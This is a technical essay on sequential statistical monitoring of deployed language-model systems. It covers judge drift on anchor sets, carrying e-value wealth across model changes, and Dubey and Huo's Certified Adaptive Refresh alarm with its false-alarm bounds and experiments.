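Some tasks have no firm standard to use as a fixed reference. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the correlation between human raters of emotional-support conversations at no more than about 0.45. An anchor process can still detect a changed judge on such tasks, because the labels stay fixed and their errors are already in the baseline. But if the new judge disagrees with those labels more than the old one did, that is poor evidence that it is worse.

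Anchors can also misjudge the size of a change if they do not resemble current replies. Zhang and Yang measured a shift of 0.30 standard deviations for Gemma on their anchors, but only 0.11 on the wider pool. For the update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the shift was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. The share of changed accept-or-reject decisions was 12.5% on the anchors and 33% on the pool. Subtracting the anchor shift from current grades would have overcorrected for Gemma and left much of the shift in the GPT grades.

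If the judge changes on only one kind of case, the rule can wrongly attribute the change to the model. Li's anchors form one pool across topics, while the model monitor tests each topic separately. Suppose a new judge is harsher only on disputed claims, and these make up a fifth of the anchors. The average shift across the anchors is then a fifth of the shift on disputed claims, and for small shifts the anchor alarm needs roughly 25 times as many readings as it would if every anchor shifted by the full amount. The model monitor for disputed claims measures the full drop, so it may raise its alarm long before the anchor alarm, and the rule would then attribute the drop to the model. Separate anchors for each important topic would prevent this, but they need more labels, more judge calls and a stricter alarm level for each process.

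## One alarm across several method changes

When the insurer changes its method, its calibration set cannot support a threshold for the new method, because the scores come from the old one. The insurer may also lose the wealth of a running alarm, which is the accumulated result of its past bets against a hypothesis. Those bets were fair when the insurer placed them and remain so after the model changes. Whether the insurer can keep betting with the same wealth depends on the hypothesis it is testing.

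### When wealth carries over

Suppose each case t multiplies wealth by a non-negative factor fₜ, so that Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × fₜ. Suppose also that, if hypothesis H is true, the expected value of fₜ given everything before case t is at most 1. Then, under H, expected wealth after each case is at most the wealth before it, and Ville's inequality holds for the whole series. The factors can come from different models, score scales and betting rules. The insurer may even change the method in response to the evidence so far, because the expected value is conditional on everything before case t, including that decision.

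*Safe Testing* (2019) develops this idea as *optional continuation*. A researcher can look at the result of one trial, decide to run another, and multiply the evidence from both. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) adds that the researcher must fix each new factor, and the rule for combining it with the earlier ones, before seeing the new data. Ordinary p-values from whole trials don't allow this kind of continuation. If a second trial takes place only because of how the first turned out, the two p-values are not independent, even though the data are separate.

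H must also stay the same. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) warns that successive trials rarely test exactly the same claim, because populations, endpoints and definitions change. A product of factors for two different claims is evidence only against the statement that both are true. If the insurer multiplied the wealth from a bet on the judge by the wealth from a bet on the model, a large product would not show which had changed.

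### Hypotheses that keep their meaning

The ordinary conformal test martingale tests the hypothesis that all scores are exchangeable, which a known method change usually makes false. If the insurer keeps ranking new scores among old ones, the martingale's wealth may grow, but that growth would only be evidence of the change the insurer made itself.

**The hypothesis is that scores are exchangeable within each epoch, given the past.** The insurer empties the reference set at each method change and ranks new scores only against others from the same epoch. If the hypothesis holds, the p-values are again independent and uniform, so the bets stay fair and the wealth carries over. If wealth was 8 before the change, it only has to grow by a factor of 12.5 to reach 100.

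This hypothesis does not cover differences between epochs. If the new model is worse from its first case, all its scores are equally bad, so their ranks look normal. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. When the harmful shift came at the start of the stream, the martingales did not grow. When it came slightly later, only a small fraction of the 50 martingales detected it, although it lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

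The insurer can keep testing the hypothesis that **the model's replies are exchangeable** across the method change if only the judge is new and the insurer has kept the old replies. The new judge rescores all stored replies, and the insurer ranks each later reply among them. If the replies are exchangeable, the newest one is equally likely to be any of those seen so far, whichever fixed judge ranks them. Its rank also gives no information about the order of the earlier replies, which is all the earlier p-values depended on. The bets therefore stay fair, provided the insurer did not use the stored replies to choose the judge. If the model changed on the same weekend, this martingale can still detect that change. Rerunning a new model on old questions would not help in the same way, because a worse model would do worse on the old questions too.

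**Misses stay within the certified allowance.** An *allowance* is a certified upper bound on the miss rate of one *configuration* (a method and its threshold). Two models can have different scores and thresholds, but a miss is the same event for both, so the claim that no configuration exceeds its allowance means the same thing after the model changes.

The last hypothesis also has gaps. If the insurer calibrates a worse model from scratch, the miss rate stays near the target and the decline shows only in the sizes of the prediction sets. If a miss is defined as a judge's grade above a threshold, changing the judge also changes what counts as a miss.

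| Hypothesis | After a known method change | What the alarm can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| All scores are exchangeable | Usually false | Not applicable |
| Scores are exchangeable within each epoch | Keeps its meaning | Any shift at the boundary |
| Replies are exchangeable | Keeps its meaning if only the judge is new and it rescores the old replies | Changes that leave the ranks uniform |
| Misses stay within the allowance | Keeps its meaning if a miss does | A decline that only enlarges the sets, and any excess below the allowance |

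### The protocol of Certified Adaptive Refresh

In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) base an alarm on the allowance hypothesis. Their system answers questions using documents held at several sites that cannot share them. Each site scores the same list of candidate answers with a copy of the same model, and a central hub combines the scores into one prediction set. The guarantee does not depend on this arrangement, so it also covers an insurer with a single model.

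1. Choose the next configuration, using anything observed so far. Only then draw fresh labelled cases to calibrate it.
2. Compute the threshold and the allowance, and charge the certificate's error probability to a total budget δ_cal. Certificates that the operator computes and then discards count too.
3. Before each case, fix the configuration, threshold, allowance bₜ and stake λₜ.
4. Once the correct answer is known, set Mₜ to 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and update the wealth, which starts at E₀ = 1:

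Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁{1 + λₜ(Mₜ − bₜ)}

The stake lies between 0 and 1/bₜ, which keeps the wealth from going negative. The operator never resets the wealth, and raises an alarm when it reaches 1/δ_e, where δ_e is a second error budget.

Under the first rule, the calibration cases must be new given everything already observed. The insurer could use labelled cases that it set aside and never examined, but not stored cases that it has already used for monitoring, even if it rescores them. Before seeing the calibration cases, the operator may compare any number of candidate models without a correction. To choose a model after seeing them, it can list the candidates in advance and certify all of them, giving each a share of the budget.

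The allowance has to bound the miss rate of the particular threshold in use, because the alarm bets against that threshold repeatedly. Average coverage is not enough, because an alarm that tests against the 10% target could eventually go off falsely on every threshold whose true miss rate is above 10%.

With n = 100, k = 91 and independent scores, the true miss rate follows the Beta(10, 91) distribution. This rate exceeds 0.175 with probability 0.0125, so a certificate error of 0.0125 gives an allowance of 17.5%.

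With a stake of 1, a miss multiplies wealth by 1.825 and a covered case multiplies it by 0.825. At a miss rate of 17.5%, the average multiplier is 1. If the miss rate rises to 30%, the best constant stake makes wealth grow by about 4.8% per case, so wealth reaches an alarm level of 40 after about 80 cases. At 20%, reaching that level takes nearly 1,800 cases. At 15%, the alarm has no power, even though misses are 50% more frequent than the target. A larger calibration set brings the allowance closer to the target. With 1,000 cases, the allowance would be about 12%.

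### Why the false-alarm bound holds

If every configuration keeps its miss rate within its allowance whenever its certificate is correct, the probability that the alarm ever goes off is at most δ_e + δ_cal. Dubey and Huo prove this with a second wealth process, Ẽₜ, which equals Eₜ as long as every certificate used so far is correct and drops permanently to zero once an incorrect one is used. The operator cannot observe Ẽₜ, but the proof only requires that it exist.

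**The bets are fair.** The stake λₜ and allowance bₜ are fixed before case t. If the certificates so far are correct, the probability pₜ of a miss, given everything known before case t, is at most bₜ. The factor multiplying Ẽₜ₋₁ then has expected value 1 + λₜ(pₜ − bₜ), which is at most 1. If a certificate is wrong, Ẽₜ is zero and stays there. In both cases the expected value of Ẽₜ does not rise, so by Ville's inequality it reaches 1/δ_e with probability at most δ_e.

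**The certificates are rarely wrong.** Given everything before attempt r, the certificate from attempt r is wrong with probability at most δᵣ. The shares δᵣ add up to at most δ_cal, so the probability that at least one certificate is wrong is at most δ_cal. This holds even if the attempts depend on each other and their number is not known in advance.

**The two processes agree unless a certificate fails.** The real wealth can reach 1/δ_e only if Ẽₜ does or if some certificate is wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives

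P(Eₜ ever reaches 1/δ_e) ≤ δ_e + δ_cal.

For a total of 5%, the insurer could set both budgets to 2.5% and the alarm level to 40. An alarm level of 20 would use the whole 5% on the bets and leave nothing for faulty certificates.

Within an epoch, each new score must follow the distribution of the calibration scores, whatever has happened before. Exchangeability alone is not enough. If drift breaks this condition, the alarm is meant to go off only when misses rise above the allowance. Between epochs, the scores may change in any way.

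### The price of repeated certificates

If an operator issues 100 independent certificates and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.994. The operator can avoid this by dividing a single 5% error budget, δ_cal, among the certificates in one of two ways. If the operator expects at most R certificates, each can get δ_cal/R. If the operator cannot set a limit, attempt r can get a share of 6/(π²r²), because these shares add up to 1 over infinitely many attempts. The first attempt gets 61% of the budget and the tenth gets 0.6%. With R = 100 for the equal split, the probability of any error after 100 independent certificates is about 0.049 under both schemes.

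This loosens the allowances. With 100 calibration cases, a certificate error of 5% gives an allowance of 15.2%. Reducing the error to 0.05% raises the allowance to 22.0%, so the alarm would not go off if the miss rate doubled from its 10% target to 20%. With 1,000 calibration cases, the allowance at 0.05% error would be about 13%.

A wrong certificate doesn't necessarily cause a false alarm. Dubey and Huo simulated 100 changes with 100 cases after each. Without a shared budget, 99.2% of runs had an alarm or a wrong certificate, but at most 2.6% had an alarm. An epoch of 100 cases is too short for a bettor to gain much from a slightly low allowance. Longer epochs would give less protection, and the guarantee has lapsed whatever their length.

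Breaking the timing rule pushed the false alarm rate above its 5% limit. The rate was 15% when the simulated operator chose the allowance after seeing whether the case was a miss. It stayed between 2.3% and 2.9% under six schedules that set varying allowances in advance.

Some changes need no new certificate. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) gives a similar lifetime error budget to an AI system that revises its own statistical analyses, and sorts the revisions by the evidence they require. An added check that can only veto a finding uses none of the budget, because it cannot create a false finding. Likewise, if the insurer adds a step that can only add answers to the existing prediction sets, the miss rate cannot rise and the old allowance still holds.

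### To reset or not to reset

An operator might prefer to start each epoch with a wealth of 1. If the insurer did this for 20 epochs and raised the alarm at 40 in each, the probability of at least one false alarm could reach 40%, even with correct certificates. Dubey and Huo allow resets if the operator divides δ_e among the epochs. Sharing 2.5% equally among 20 epochs raises each epoch's alarm level from 40 to 800.

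Never resetting the wealth has a drawback too, because it can delay an alarm. If wealth has fallen to 0.01 when misses rise to 30%, against an allowance of 17.5%, it must grow a hundredfold to regain its starting value of 1 and 4,000-fold to reach the alarm threshold of 40.

| Wealth at the method change | Cases to the alarm without a reset | Cases to the alarm with a paid reset |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49 | 143 |
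| 1 | 79 | 143 |
| 0.01 | 178 | 143 |

*Approximate number of cases with the best constant stake, for 20 equal shares of δ_e = 0.025.*

With equal shares for R epochs, a reset helps only if wealth has fallen below 1/R. The insurer can also run two processes, giving half of δ_e to one that never resets and half to one that resets at each change. This doubles both alarm levels and delays the alarm by only about 15 cases compared with the better choice. Liu and colleagues divide the initial wealth among their restarts on the same principle.

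How far wealth falls in a quiet period depends on the bettor. Dubey and Huo's betting rule sets each stake from past outcomes. In one test with misses well below the allowance, it bet on only about one case in a thousand, so wealth hardly moved. The Simple Jumper bets on every case, and in the simulation by Vovk and colleagues its small losses reduced median wealth to 10⁻¹⁷²⁰ after a million cases. That number is too small for a computer to store in the usual format, and a naive program began to give wrong results shortly before case 200,000. A process meant to run for years should therefore record the logarithm of wealth.

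Vovk and colleagues also offer a way to recover from such losses without a reset. They raise an alarm at case n when the CUSUM statistic reaches 4n. In their simulations with uniform p-values, the chance of any false alarm in the first million cases was below 1%. They estimate that after about 900 quiet cases, this rule becomes faster than waiting for wealth to reach 100. Because p-values are also uniform when the insurer ranks scores within each epoch, the same limit applies across method changes.

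Resetting the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure after each alarm limits false alarms to at most one in c cases in the long run. Prinster and colleagues use the same kind of restart in one version of their monitor. With the insurer's earlier alarm level of 2,600, this limit allows about ten false alarms in ten years. That may suit an operator who can retrain cheaply after each alarm, but it does not support the claim that, with 95% probability, no alarm in the whole deployment was false.

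Dubey and Huo's alarm stays on once it has gone off, so an insurer that expects to repair its model and continue monitoring should reserve a share of δ_e for a new process. The theorem does not guarantee that the repair worked.

### Tests on harmful shifts

In the main test, Dubey and Huo ran a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on MMLU-Pro questions with ten answer options each. The first 500 questions came from a mix of subjects, and the rest came from a single subject. The total error budget was 5%. In a separate audit, a shift counted as harmful if it pushed the miss rate above the allowance.

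All 210 runs with a harmful shift raised an alarm within 5,000 queries, 85.7% of them by query 1,500. None of the 222 runs with a benign shift or no shift raised an alarm, nor did the 18 runs where the audit was inconclusive.

This complete separation is partly due to the size of the shifts. In the six subjects that were harmful under all five calibrations, the average miss rate was between 23% and 48%, while the allowances ranged from 7.5% to 19.9%. Biology, with an average miss rate of 11.9%, was harmful under two calibrations and benign under three. The runs are also far from independent, because they repeatedly drew from fixed pools of 30 questions. Before any shift, the prediction sets contained an average of 8.6 of the ten options, so they would have been little help in answering the questions.

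The result for philosophy, the most harmful subject, held up in a follow-up on questions that the first test had not used. All 30 shifted runs raised an alarm, with a median delay of 149 queries, and none of the 30 matching runs without a shift did.

### A change of model under one alarm

The model stayed the same in all those runs. In a smaller experiment, Dubey and Huo switched partway through from a version with 1.5 billion parameters to one with 0.5 billion, and also did the reverse. Each had 100 fresh calibration cases, a 10% target and an allowance of 17.5%. For comparison, they also set the new model's threshold using the old model's scores.

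| Replacement | Questions | Misses after fresh calibration | Misses with the old model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large to small | Unchanged | 8.9% (no alarms) | 15.4% (no alarms) |
| Small to large | Unchanged | 7.5% (no alarms) | 5.4% (no alarms) |
| Large to small | Shifted to philosophy | 22.0% (95.5%) | 30.3% (100%) |
| Small to large | Shifted to philosophy | 21.0% (92.5%) | 14.0% (no alarms) |

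*Average miss rate after the replacement, with the share of runs that raised an alarm in brackets; 200 runs per cell.*

When the questions stayed the same, the small model's miss rate was 8.9% with fresh calibration, which is below the target, and 15.4% with calibration on the old, large model's scores. The small model's scores run higher, so the large model's threshold was too strict for it. The alarm did not detect this error because 15.4% is above the target but within the allowance. The insurer therefore cannot rely on the alarm to detect a skipped recalibration.

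When the questions shifted, the operator replaced the model once the accumulated evidence, or wealth, reached a tenth of the alarm level. This happened in 186 of 200 runs in each direction. The wealth carried over, so if the shift persisted under the new model, the wealth had to grow only about tenfold more to trigger the alarm.

The runs with unchanged questions are weak evidence about false alarms, because the bettor placed hardly any bets. Dubey and Huo therefore mixed in enough hard questions to bring the miss rate close to the allowance. The alarm then went off in 2.5% of runs in one direction and 1.5% in the other, within the 5% limit. They replaced only the model, and only once per run, leaving the document collections and search software unchanged. The main results come from stored scores rather than a live service.

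### Comparison with conformal martingales and CUSUM

Dubey and Huo compared their alarm with three others on 2,000 synthetic streams of 5,000 cases each. The miss rate was 10% until case 2,000 and higher after that. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts had an advantage because they received the true post-change miss rate.

| | Dubey and Huo | Conformal martingale | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
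| Misses rise to 12.3% | 60.3% | 34.3% | 91.7% | 93.6% |
| Misses rise to 14.6% | 98.7% | 97.0% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Misses rise to 41.0% | 98.8% | 97.5% | 98.7% | 98.5% |

*Share of streams in which each alarm detected the change.*

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts were also faster, with median delays of 24 to 442 cases for the four larger increases tested, compared with 139 to 1,101 for Dubey and Huo's alarm. But Dubey and Huo had set the two classical alarms for streams of 5,000 cases. When unchanged streams ran to 20,000 cases, the classical alarms went off falsely in 19% to 27% of streams, above the 5% target, compared with 3.6% for Dubey and Huo's alarm and 1.5% for the conformal martingale.

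The alarm based on misses did better here than it would with a real certificate, because Dubey and Huo set its allowance to the exact miss rate before the change. With an allowance of 17.5% from 100 calibration cases, it would have no power against an increase to 12.3% or 14.6%. This helps reconcile the result with Prinster and colleagues' tests, where betting on ranks was much faster than a sequential test on misses, which needed an additional set of cases to estimate the original error rate.

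The two kinds of alarm also respond to different events. Dubey and Huo changed the scores in three ways that left every miss the same. The conformal martingale raised an alarm in 14% to 97% of streams, while the alarm based on misses went off in 0.3%. An insurer that only wants to know whether its prediction sets remain reliable would consider the martingale's alarms a nuisance, but it would need them if it wanted early notice that the model is becoming less certain.

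### Conditions that an operator may not meet

The wealth can change only when the insurer learns the correct answer. If the insurer decides in advance which cases reviewers will check, it can skip betting on the others and the guarantee still holds. Dubey and Huo allow for late answers only with a single configuration and independent misses, and only if the delay is unrelated to whether the case was a miss. The insurer's disputed claims take longest to review and have the most misses, so a single alarm would violate the condition on delay. Separate alarms for billing questions and disputed claims, each with part of the error budget, would come closer to meeting it.

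The theorem also requires a finite list of candidate answers, so it does not cover free text. If the system creates a new list for each question, a list that lacks the correct answer must count as a miss.

Finally, the protocol assumes that the operator controls when the configuration changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits, points out that evidence about a hosted model can go out of date without the auditor noticing, because the provider controls both the model and the information about it. Dubey and Huo's protocol treats a silent update as drift within an epoch. The hypothesis being tested stays the same, so an alarm is still evidence of excess misses. But the operator doesn't recalibrate after the update, and the miss rate could rise from 10% to 17% without setting off the alarm.

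*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which the developer announces updates and has no labels. Before an update, the developer commits to a description of the inputs whose answers it intends to change. A comparison of the old and new models then tests whether behaviour also changed elsewhere. The certificates for successive updates combine into one bound on unintended change over the model's lifetime. The insurer could use this bound to judge whether an update affected questions it was supposed to leave alone, but not whether the new answers were better or worse.
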